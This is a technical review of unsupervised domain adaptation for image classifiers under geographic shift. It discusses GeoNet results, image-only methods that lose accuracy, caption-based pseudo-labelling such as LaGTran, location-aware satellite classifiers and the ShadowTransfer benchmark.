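If an object's appearance f and its background b are independent once the class is known, as Kalluri and colleagues assume, the odds that a picture shows class y rather than class y′ are a product of three ratios:

P(y | f, b) / P(y′ | f, b) = [P(y) / P(y′)] × [P(b | y) / P(b | y′)] × [P(f | y) / P(f | y′)].

In a made-up example, mailboxes and hydrants are equally common in the American photographs, but hydrants are four times as likely as mailboxes to have a shop behind them and three times as likely to look like a red pillar. If a classifier that has learned these ratios is given an Asian photograph of a red pillar mailbox in front of a shop, the odds it assigns to mailbox over hydrant are 1 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, a probability of about 8 percent.

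If mailboxes are three times as common as hydrants in Asia, correcting the class proportions raises the odds of a mailbox to 3/12, or a probability of 20 percent. The classifier still predicts "hydrant" because the correction leaves the ratios for background and appearance as they were in America.

The independence assumption can make the product wrong even within one region. If every red pillar in the American photographs stood in front of a shop, the background would add no information beyond the pillar. The correct odds would be 1/3, but the product would give 1/12 because it counts the same evidence twice. Real photographs contain many such pairings, so the lost accuracy does not divide exactly into context, design and label shift.

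### The loss of accuracy in Asia

A ResNet-50 trained on American scenes correctly classified 56.35 percent of the American test images but only 36.27 percent of the Asian ones. Kalluri and colleagues also made a balanced subset of the data to find out how much of this kind of loss came from class proportions. Accuracy still dropped by 12.9 and 15.4 points on that subset, so unequal proportions cannot explain the whole loss.

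Unfamiliar objects and backgrounds may not explain all of the remaining drops, because the Asian test photographs may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as framing or image quality. The target-supervised ceiling is therefore a better guide to what adaptation could achieve than the American network's accuracy on American photographs.

### Eight methods that all lost accuracy

GeoPlaces and GeoImNet each allow adaptation from the United States to Asia and from Asia to the United States, which gives four transfers. Kalluri and colleagues ran eight adaptation methods on each transfer. In all 32 cases, top-1 accuracy was lower than with source-only training.

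These 32 results are not independent, because all eight methods are compared with the same baseline in each transfer. An unusually high baseline would make all eight look worse. That probably did not happen for GeoPlaces from the United States to Asia, where source-only training in UDA-Bench later reached 36.12 percent, almost the same as the original 36.27.

One of the eight methods, MemSAC, was designed for datasets with hundreds of classes. Kalluri, Sharma and Chandraker (2022), in *MemSAC*, added a loss to CDAN that pulls each target image toward source images of the same class. For a target image j, the loss is

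−log [ Σ exp(φᵢⱼ / 0.07) over source images i of the same class ÷ Σ exp(φᵢⱼ / 0.07) over all stored source images ],

where φᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of two images' features. Since the target image has no label, MemSAC uses the most common class among the five source images most similar to it.

A training batch contains only 32 source images. With 345 equally common classes, the chance that at least one of those images shares a given target image's class is about 9 percent. MemSAC therefore keeps the features of about 48,000 recent source images, or roughly 139 per class.

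It worked well on DomainNet. Averaged over twelve transfers between photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, source-only accuracy was 35.98 percent with a ResNet-50. DANN reached 40.58 percent, MemSAC 47.26 and the target-supervised ceiling 70.32. MemSAC's relative gain was therefore

100 × (47.26 − 35.98) / (70.32 − 35.98) = 33 percent.

The same two methods had negative relative gains on GeoPlaces.

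| Method | DomainNet, average of 12 transfers | GeoPlaces, United States to Asia |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 13% | about −50% |
| MemSAC | 33% | about −12% |

DANN increased the distance to the ceiling by half. The exact percentages for GeoPlaces should be treated with some caution because the ceiling depends on Asian training labels that came from tags. If cleaner labels widened the gap between the baseline and the ceiling by half, DANN's relative gain would be −33 percent and MemSAC's −8 percent, but the losses in accuracy points would be the same.

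The number of classes may explain part of the contrast with Office-31 and VisDA. Kalluri and colleagues varied the number of DomainNet classes in one transfer. With 10 to 30 classes, most methods improved accuracy by similar amounts. With a few hundred, the gains shrank, and some methods fell below the baseline. On all 345 classes, four of the thirteen earlier methods they tested had lower average accuracy than source-only training. One was RSDA, which lost 6.3 points, although a version of it had led the comparison on the original Office-31.

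DANN and MemSAC gained accuracy on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. GeoPlaces has only 205, so something about it other than the number of classes must have made them fail there.

### Adaptation when some classes are missing

GeoUniDA adds a further difficulty, because 138 of the source classes never appear in the target and 138 of the target classes never appear in the source. A classifier has to recognize the 62 shared classes and label everything else "unknown". The usual measure is the H-score,

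H = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the accuracy on the shared classes and b is the accuracy in identifying unknown images. A classifier needs both to be high to score well.

GeoNet included results for three methods designed for this problem. *Tell, Don't Show!* (Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker, 2024) later added a source-only baseline, which predicts "unknown" when its highest class probability is too low.

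| Method | Shared classes | Unknown images | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 38.00 | 73.90 | 50.20 |
| UniDA | 27.64 | 43.93 | 33.93 |
| OVANet | 36.54 | 66.89 | 47.26 |
| DANCE | 38.54 | 78.73 | 51.75 |

DANCE beat the baseline by 1.6 points, and the other two methods fell below it. DANCE improved mainly at detecting images from unknown classes. Its accuracy on the shared classes in Asian photographs was only half a point higher than the baseline's.

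### The same code and backbone on DomainNet and GeoPlaces

The DomainNet and GeoPlaces results above come from separate papers, so differences in code could explain part of the contrast. Kalluri and colleagues removed that problem by using UDA-Bench to run four methods on both datasets with the same code and a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same million ImageNet images. The four include ToAlign, which concentrates the alignment on features that matter for classification, and DALN, which uses the classifier itself to tell the domains apart.

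The last column gives the GeoPlaces results after pretraining on a million labeled images from Places-205 instead of ImageNet.

| Method | DomainNet, photographs to clip art | GeoPlaces, United States to Asia | GeoPlaces, Places pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 41.46 | 34.55 | 41.95 |
| ToAlign | 49.29 | 30.42 | 34.90 |
| MemSAC | 50.75 | 32.98 | 40.16 |
| MDD | 42.40 | 30.84 | 37.90 |
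| DALN | 47.59 | 26.85 | 36.23 |

All four methods gained accuracy on DomainNet but lost accuracy on GeoPlaces. DALN, for example, gained 6.1 points on DomainNet and lost 7.7 on GeoPlaces. Poor checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain the losses, because UDA-Bench uses oracle selection.

Overlap with the pretraining data cannot by itself explain the contrast, because the same ImageNet backbone led to gains on one dataset and losses on the other.

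Pretraining on Places gives a more direct test because the backbone has learned from labeled pictures of scenes. Kalluri and colleagues removed any Places images that also appear in GeoPlaces. This backbone raised source-only accuracy by 7.4 points, but adaptation then lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 7.1 points. All four adaptation methods also lowered accuracy with a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

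In further tests with three kinds of label-free pretraining, each on the same three image collections, MemSAC lost accuracy in eight of the nine cases and gained 0.6 points in the other. The losses were mostly small, between 0.3 and 2.9 points, but changing the pretraining data did not make MemSAC useful for GeoPlaces.

### A better backbone without adaptation

A developer can gain more by replacing the ResNet-50 than by using any of these four adaptation methods. The following networks in UDA-Bench are roughly similar in size, and all were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained only on American scenes.

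| Backbone | Accuracy in the United States | Accuracy in Asia | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.17 | 36.12 | 21.05 |
| ResMLP | 58.99 | 38.11 | 20.88 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.39 | 40.30 | 20.09 |
| DeiT | 61.65 | 40.34 | 21.31 |
| Swin | 63.11 | 42.53 | 20.58 |

Swin is 6.4 points more accurate than ResNet-50 in Asia, but its advantage is almost as large in the United States, so the gap between the regions stays at about 21 points.

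Swin reduced the drop for some style shifts but not all. It cut the photograph-to-clip-art drop in DomainNet from 37.0 to 30.5 points and the art-to-product drop in Office-Home from 6.8 to 3.6, but the drop from bird photographs to drawings stayed at about 28 points. So a persistent gap is not unique to geography, but the newer networks' greater tolerance of style changes does not seem to help with Asian scenes.

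The 7.4-point improvement from Places pretraining may overstate what a developer could expect in a country with no labeled photographs. Places-205 is a general collection, so some of its labeled scenes may be from Asia. If so, the backbone was pretrained on labeled images from the target region, which UDA does not allow.

### Gains with a vision transformer

The most important evidence that adaptation does not generally fail comes from *Tell, Don't Show!*. Kalluri and colleagues tested six image-only methods on GeoNet with ViT-B, a larger vision transformer than those in the previous table. The first row gives source-only accuracy, and the others give each method's gain or loss in points.

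| Method | GeoImNet, US to Asia | GeoImNet, Asia to US | GeoPlaces, US to Asia | GeoPlaces, Asia to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only accuracy | 52.46 | 51.91 | 44.90 | 36.85 |
| CDAN | +2.02 | +1.96 | −2.02 | −0.64 |
| MemSAC | +0.56 | +2.46 | −2.85 | +1.48 |
| ToAlign | +3.21 | +4.01 | −2.58 | +1.55 |
| MDD | −0.89 | −1.18 | −2.36 | +2.38 |
| DALN | +2.90 | +3.86 | −3.84 | +3.56 |
| PMTrans | +4.30 | +5.69 | +1.28 | +3.48 |

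Adaptation beat source-only training in 16 of 24 cases, compared with none of the 32 original cases. PMTrans, which trains a transformer on mixtures of patches from source and target images, gained accuracy in all four transfers. Geographic shift therefore does not always cause negative transfer. But five of the six methods lost 2 to 4 points from the United States to Asia on GeoPlaces, the transfer that UDA-Bench also tested.

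The change of backbone also weakens the contrast with DomainNet. With Swin-B, a larger version of Swin, *Tell, Don't Show!* lists MemSAC at 59.11 percent on DomainNet and source-only training at 60.38. MemSAC is therefore about 1 point worse than source-only training, whereas it was 11 points better with a ResNet-50. The Swin-B comparison is less reliable than the one in UDA-Bench, because *Tell, Don't Show!* took its adaptation results from earlier work, and the baseline may come from different code.

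Kalluri and Chandraker took part in all of these studies of GeoNet, so the experiments are not fully independent. Sheng, Wang and Liang (2023) provide an outside test in *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge*. They trained a Swin-B on the American images, sampling rare classes more often to balance the source data, and then adapted it by self-training on the unlabeled Asian images. The table gives top-3 accuracy for GeoPlaces and GeoImNet and the H-score for GeoUniDA, all on the challenge's test sets.

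| Task | Organizers' baseline | Their source model | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | 41.60 | 50.24 | 51.23 |
| GeoImNet | 49.65 | 63.31 | 64.49 |
| GeoUniDA | 53.59 | 70.24 | 74.43 |

Self-training improved all three results, as well as results on GeoNet's own Asian test images. But on GeoPlaces and GeoImNet it added only about 1 point, roughly a tenth of the total improvement over the organizers' baseline. The rest of the improvement came from a better source model.

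The GeoPlaces gain may also depend on the metric. Sheng and colleagues found the pseudo-labels for scenes too inaccurate, so they trained on the network's two most likely classes for each image. This could help keep the true class among the top three predictions without making it the first. The gain could be smaller or even negative on top-1 accuracy, which the other GeoNet experiments used.

A plausible explanation for the larger gain on GeoUniDA is that the method separates confident from uncertain predictions more clearly, which should help the network detect unknown classes. It trains on pseudo-labels for images with confident predictions and makes uncertain predictions more uncertain. The published results do not split the H-score into accuracy on shared and unknown classes, so they don't show whether recognition of the shared classes also improved.

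### Unlabeled photographs that differ from the test images

UDA assumes that the unlabeled target images come from the same distribution as the test images. GeoPlaces may violate this assumption because its Asian training images were collected by tag, while people labeled the test images. A tag search can return pictures that show none of the 205 scenes, and its most frequent classes may differ from those in the test set.

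Either problem could make adaptation reduce accuracy instead of improving it. DANN aligns the irrelevant pictures with American scenes, and MemSAC assigns each one the class of its nearest source images and pulls it toward that class. If the unlabeled and test images had different class proportions, even a perfect estimate from the unlabeled images would be wrong for the test images.

The ViT-B results fit this explanation. On GeoPlaces, five of the six methods lost accuracy when the tagged Asian photographs were the unlabeled target, and five of the six gained when those photographs were the source. In UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues also found that adding more unlabeled Asian scenes rarely helped a DeiT network and sometimes hurt it, which could happen if the extra images pulled the network further from the test distribution.

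This is not proof, since other differences between the two directions could produce the same pattern. The source-only network was 8 points less accurate from Asia to the United States, which left more room for improvement. With the original ResNet-50 networks, adaptation reduced accuracy in both directions, and also on GeoImNet. A cleaner test would be to adapt the network to some of the human-labeled Asian photographs, without using their labels, and evaluate it on the rest.

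Better photographs might therefore reduce the losses on GeoPlaces. But a developer who needs unlabeled images from another country would probably also collect them by searching the web for tags. The mismatch makes GeoPlaces a poorer test of how adaptation handles geography alone, though it may make the results more relevant to practice.

### Default settings and uncorrected class proportions

The GeoNet experiments used hyperparameters from the original papers, most of which had tuned them for other kinds of shift. Better settings could have prevented some of the drops in accuracy. Most of these methods reduce to source-only training as the weight of the adaptation loss approaches zero, so a low enough weight should keep them close to that baseline. Tan and colleagues had lowered the weights for their long-tailed tests.

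Settings borrowed from another dataset can still work. Kalluri and colleagues chose MemSAC's main settings by its accuracy on one transfer, from bird photographs to drawings, and then used them on DomainNet, where MemSAC gained 11 points. It lost accuracy on GeoPlaces, though. The 32 losses are therefore good evidence that the usual settings are risky on GeoNet, but not that every setting would fail.

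That difference may matter little to a developer. Without labels from Asia, a developer cannot measure whether the default weight is too high, and the validators in the earlier re-runs often failed to identify the best network. Other geographic tasks show a similar risk. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests shadow detection in overhead images of new cities. Six of the eight methods it tested lost more accuracy on average than source-only training, though these methods had no images from the target city.

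The original GeoNet experiments also did not correct for differences in class proportions. The re-sampling and re-weighting used in RLSbench might have helped, especially for methods such as DANN that match whole distributions. DANN gained accuracy on DomainNet without these corrections, but the benefit of reducing a large difference in style may have outweighed the harm from unequal proportions there.

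Testing the adaptation methods on the balanced subset could help separate these effects. If they beat source-only training there, unequal proportions would be a likely cause of the original losses. If they still lost accuracy, the more likely causes would be unfamiliar objects and surroundings, or unlabeled images that do not resemble the test set. The drops of 12.9 and 15.4 points come from networks without adaptation, so they show that a shift remains after balancing but not whether adaptation could reduce it.

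## Geographic adaptation with captions and location data

Most of the methods that failed on GeoNet had only images from the target region. Web photographs usually come with tags or descriptions, and some have coordinates. Training on the text as well raises accuracy considerably. In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri and colleagues used captions to reach an average top-1 accuracy of 60.2 percent on GeoNet with a ViT-B backbone. Source-only training reached 46.5 percent with the same backbone, and the best image-only method reached 50.2. Location data have helped mainly with satellite images and with predicting where a classifier will do badly.

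### How captions supply target labels

The method, LaGTran, needs some text for the training photographs in both regions, but labels only for the source.

1. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, learns to predict the class of each source photograph from its text alone.
2. This text classifier then predicts a class from the text of each target photograph, and the prediction becomes the photograph's pseudo-label.
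3. An image classifier trains on source photographs with their true labels and on target photographs with their pseudo-labels, in equal numbers.

Once trained, the classifier needs only an image. The loss weights the two groups of photographs equally, so a developer without target labels does not have to tune an adaptation weight.

LaGTran is a form of self-training in which a text classifier produces the pseudo-labels, so the image classifier does not reinforce its own mistakes as it can in selective self-training. Suppose a tourist captioned a photograph of a red pillar mailbox "posting a letter home". A text classifier that has learned from American captions to associate letters with mailboxes would label the photograph correctly, and the image classifier could then learn that the pillar is a mailbox.

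Text may shift less than pixels between regions because an object's name and use often stay the same when its shape, color and surroundings change. Kalluri and colleagues also point out that text has far fewer dimensions than images, though a short description can change too. When they moved classifiers between the United States and Asia, the text classifier lost 9.5 points of accuracy, compared with 17.1 for the image classifier.

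### Accuracy on GeoNet

For GeoNet, Kalluri and colleagues joined each photograph's tags, caption and alt-text (the description a web page supplies for an image). They compared LaGTran with zero-shot CLIP and with TextMatch, which labels each target photograph with the class whose name is most similar to its text, then trains an image classifier as LaGTran does. All the networks below are ViT-B, so the results are not comparable with the earlier ResNet-50 ones. Each column names the region of the test images, and the other region is the source.

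| Method | Objects, Asia | Objects, US | Scenes, Asia | Scenes, US | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 52.46 | 51.91 | 44.90 | 36.85 | 46.53 |
| PMTrans, images only | 56.76 | 57.60 | 46.18 | 40.33 | 50.22 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 49.84 | 53.83 | 43.41 | 54.34 | 50.36 |
| TextMatch | 49.68 | 54.82 | 53.06 | 50.11 | 51.92 |
| LaGTran | 63.67 | 64.16 | 56.14 | 57.02 | 60.24 |

LaGTran gained 11 to 20 points over source-only training in every transfer. On Asian scenes, where five of the six image-only methods lost accuracy, it gained 11 points using the same tagged photographs. A mismatch between those photographs and the test images therefore cannot fully explain why the other methods failed. The comparison does not include a ViT-B trained on target labels, so we cannot say how much of the gap LaGTran closed.

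LaGTran does not need text for every photograph. When Kalluri and colleagues kept the text for only 20 percent of the photographs and discarded target photographs without text, LaGTran still beat PMTrans on GeoNet. Accuracy rose with more text and had not levelled off when they used all of it. The choice of language model also matters. DistilBERT classified 83.5 percent of the GeoImNet texts correctly, compared with 73.9 percent for T5-small, a model of similar size.

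LaGTran also improved results on GeoUniDA, where some classes appear in only one region. It labeled a target photograph "unknown" when the text classifier's highest class probability was 0.75 or less. The H-score rose from 50.2 to 61.2 because accuracy on the shared classes rose from 38.0 to 53.0 percent, while accuracy on unknown images fell from 73.9 to 72.4 percent.

### Captions as extra supervision

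One objection to these results is that captions often name the object, so they work much like target labels. This objection applies especially to GeoNet because LaGTran's text includes users' tags, which also supplied the Asian training labels in GeoPlaces. Many GeoImNet texts probably contain the category names too, since the photographs were found by searching for those names.

The TextMatch results suggest that the objection is largely right for scenes. TextMatch, which compares the text with the class names, gained 8.2 points on Asian scenes and 13.3 on American scenes, compared with 11.2 and 20.2 for LaGTran. For objects, TextMatch lost 2.8 points in Asia and gained 2.9 in the United States, while LaGTran gained 11.2 and 12.3. Difficulty matching class names within long texts does not seem to explain TextMatch's weakness, since a version that compared every phrase of up to four words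 did slightly worse on average. So for objects, the text classifier had to learn from labeled source captions which words go with which class.

LaGTran is thus closer to training with noisy target labels than to ordinary UDA, and PMTrans had no access to the same information. The results show that a network can adapt to another continent if something other than the image classifier supplies reasonably good labels, but they leave open whether a better image-only method could do the same.

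Captions may also be missing, as they are for pictures from security cameras and robots and for most satellite images. A developer could generate them, as Kalluri and colleagues did for DomainNet with BLIP-2, a captioning network. With those captions and a Swin-B backbone, LaGTran reached 72.4 percent, 12 points above source-only training but less than 3 above PMTrans. A captioning network uses only the pixels. If it describes the red pillar as a hydrant, LaGTran will learn that mistake, so generated captions may help less across continents than the web text did.

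### Later caption methods and vision-language models

*TRUST* (Litrico, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) and *Semantically Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Diko, Furnari and colleagues, 2024) both build on LaGTran's pseudo-labels. Each paper also reports a version trained with little more than those pseudo-labels. These versions averaged 62.3 and 63.2 percent accuracy on GeoImNet, close to LaGTran's 63.9, so LaGTran's result there appears to be reproducible.

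TRUST gives less weight to pseudo-labels from captions that describe their photographs poorly. With sᵢⱼ for CLIP's similarity score between photograph i and caption j, the weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ), summed over the captions in the batch.

The weight is high when a photograph matches its own caption much better than it matches other captions. TRUST also pulls the features of two photographs together more strongly when their captions are more similar. On GeoImNet, adding only the weighting to the pseudo-labels gained 1.1 points, and adding only the caption similarity gained 3.1. When Litrico and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from CLIP's image predictions instead of the text classifier, the full method's accuracy fell from 66.4 to 61.4 percent.

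LAGUNA, by Diko and colleagues, gives each region its own reference point for every class, so American and Asian mailboxes need not have the same features. It uses a language model to measure how similar the class names are to one another. Training then makes an image's similarities to its region's reference points match its text's similarities to the class names. On GeoImNet, the full method improved on the pseudo-labels by 5.5 points, while pulling images toward one shared set of class positions improved on them by only 0.8. This supports the theoretical argument that matching features exactly is stricter than necessary.

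The next table compares both methods with vision-language models. The Qwen and InternVL models had no training on GeoNet, while the CLIP network was trained on the labeled source images. The averages are calculated from the four columns; Diko and colleagues report an average of 65.4 for LAGUNA.

| Model | Objects, Asia | Objects, US | Scenes, Asia | Scenes, US | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
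| InternVL3 8B, zero-shot | 38.95 | 41.58 | 53.66 | 52.91 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, zero-shot | 52.98 | 56.34 | 50.85 | 54.11 | 53.6 |
| CLIP, trained on the source | 57.79 | 59.12 | 48.91 | 55.89 | 55.4 |
| TRUST | 65.77 | 67.02 | 59.89 | 60.14 | 63.2 |
| LAGUNA | 67.39 | 69.97 | 61.15 | 63.51 | 65.5 |

Source-only training from CLIP beats PMTrans by 5 points without using any target images. A developer without captions may therefore gain more from a backbone pretrained on captioned images than from image-only adaptation. The two zero-shot models are small and date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

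In the zero-shot tests, CLIP was 11 points less accurate on Asian scenes than on American ones, but InternVL3 was about equally accurate on both. The difficulty of the Asian test photographs must therefore depend at least partly on what a model has learned.

Diko and colleagues also tested generated captions of different quality, but only on DomainNet. Replacing BLIP-2 with its weaker predecessor lowered LAGUNA's accuracy by about 2 points when adapting between sketches and clip art.

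### Coordinates in satellite image classification

Satellite images seldom have captions but usually have coordinates. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, gave classifiers both the image and its location. One of their datasets was FMoW, whose satellite pictures show 62 kinds of building and land use. The best version on FMoW has a separate final layer hⱼ for each continent and uses the location to decide how much each one counts:

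prediction = Σ βⱼ(location) hⱼ(image features), summed over the continents j.

The same roof pattern can then lead to different predictions in different places. Accuracy on the worst continent rose from 47.6 to 55.8 percent, while average accuracy hardly changed (67.1 and 66.6 percent). CORAL reached 49.4 percent on the worst continent and lowered the average to 65.3 percent.

The choice of version matters. Accuracy on the worst continent ranged from 49.1 to 55.8 percent across the eight versions, and the best version on FMoW was not the best on the other three datasets. On web photographs from the United States, divided into urban and rural areas, no version raised accuracy on the worse group by more than about 1 point. Crasto and Rolf assume that the training set has labeled images from every group, in different proportions from the test set, and they use no unlabeled target images, so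 their results apply to regions with few labels but not to regions with none.

### Predicting the loss before collecting images

A developer may want to know how badly a classifier will do in a new country before collecting photographs there. GEOSPOT, the distance that Zhang and colleagues propose in *OT on the Map*, can use image features, locations or both. In its simplest form, the cost of pairing a source example with a target example is

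λ × (feature distance) + (1 − λ) × (location distance),

and GEOSPOT is the lowest average cost of pairing the two datasets. The location distance can be physical distance or a comparison of features from GeoCLIP, a network pretrained to match photographs with coordinates. With GeoCLIP, two distant places can count as close if they tend to look alike.

The table shows how strongly each distance is rank-correlated with the accuracy lost when a network is tested in a country other than the one it was trained in, compared with a network trained in the test country.

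| Distance based on | GeoYFCC photographs | FMoW satellite images | GeoDE photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location features | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Physical distance | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Coordinates processed by GeoCLIP predicted the loss about as well as the images did on GeoYFCC and GeoDE, and better on FMoW. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs, which may have helped it on GeoYFCC, also drawn from Flickr, but this cannot explain the result on FMoW's satellite images. All the correlations on GeoDE are weak, so the distance does not reliably predict the loss for every kind of photograph.

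GEOSPOT can also help a developer choose where to get labeled data. When labeled data was limited to 2,000 GeoYFCC photographs, source countries selected with GEOSPOT gave better accuracy than randomly selected ones for China, Brazil and the United States. The countries selected for Brazil included Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. GEOSPOT does not adapt a classifier, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it predicts how much adaptation would help.

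### Adapting shadow detectors to a new city

The *ShadowTransfer* benchmark tests adaptation on aerial images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix. Networks learn to mark shadows in images of two of the cities, and the third city is the target. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over shadow and background. Without adaptation, networks scored 6.7 points lower on average than networks trained in the target city.

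Two of the eight adaptation methods, FDA and SegDeSiC, trained with unlabeled images from the target city. FDA gives source images the coarse color and brightness patterns of target images, and SegDeSiC aligns features by training the network to predict coordinates. Their average gaps were 6.9 and 6.7 points, so neither helped overall. SegDeSiC raised the score by 3 points with one network but lowered it by 2 with another. Several methods that used no target images did much worse, with gaps of up to 14.3 points.

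Adjusting the test images to match the brightness distribution of the training cities lowered the score in all nine cases, so differences in brightness do not seem to be the main problem. Retraining one part of the network on a quarter of the target city's labeled training images, or about 110, worked much better, recovering 69 to 88 percent of the gap on a typical image. But the right part to retrain differed between networks, and retraining the wrong one recovered little or made the results worse.
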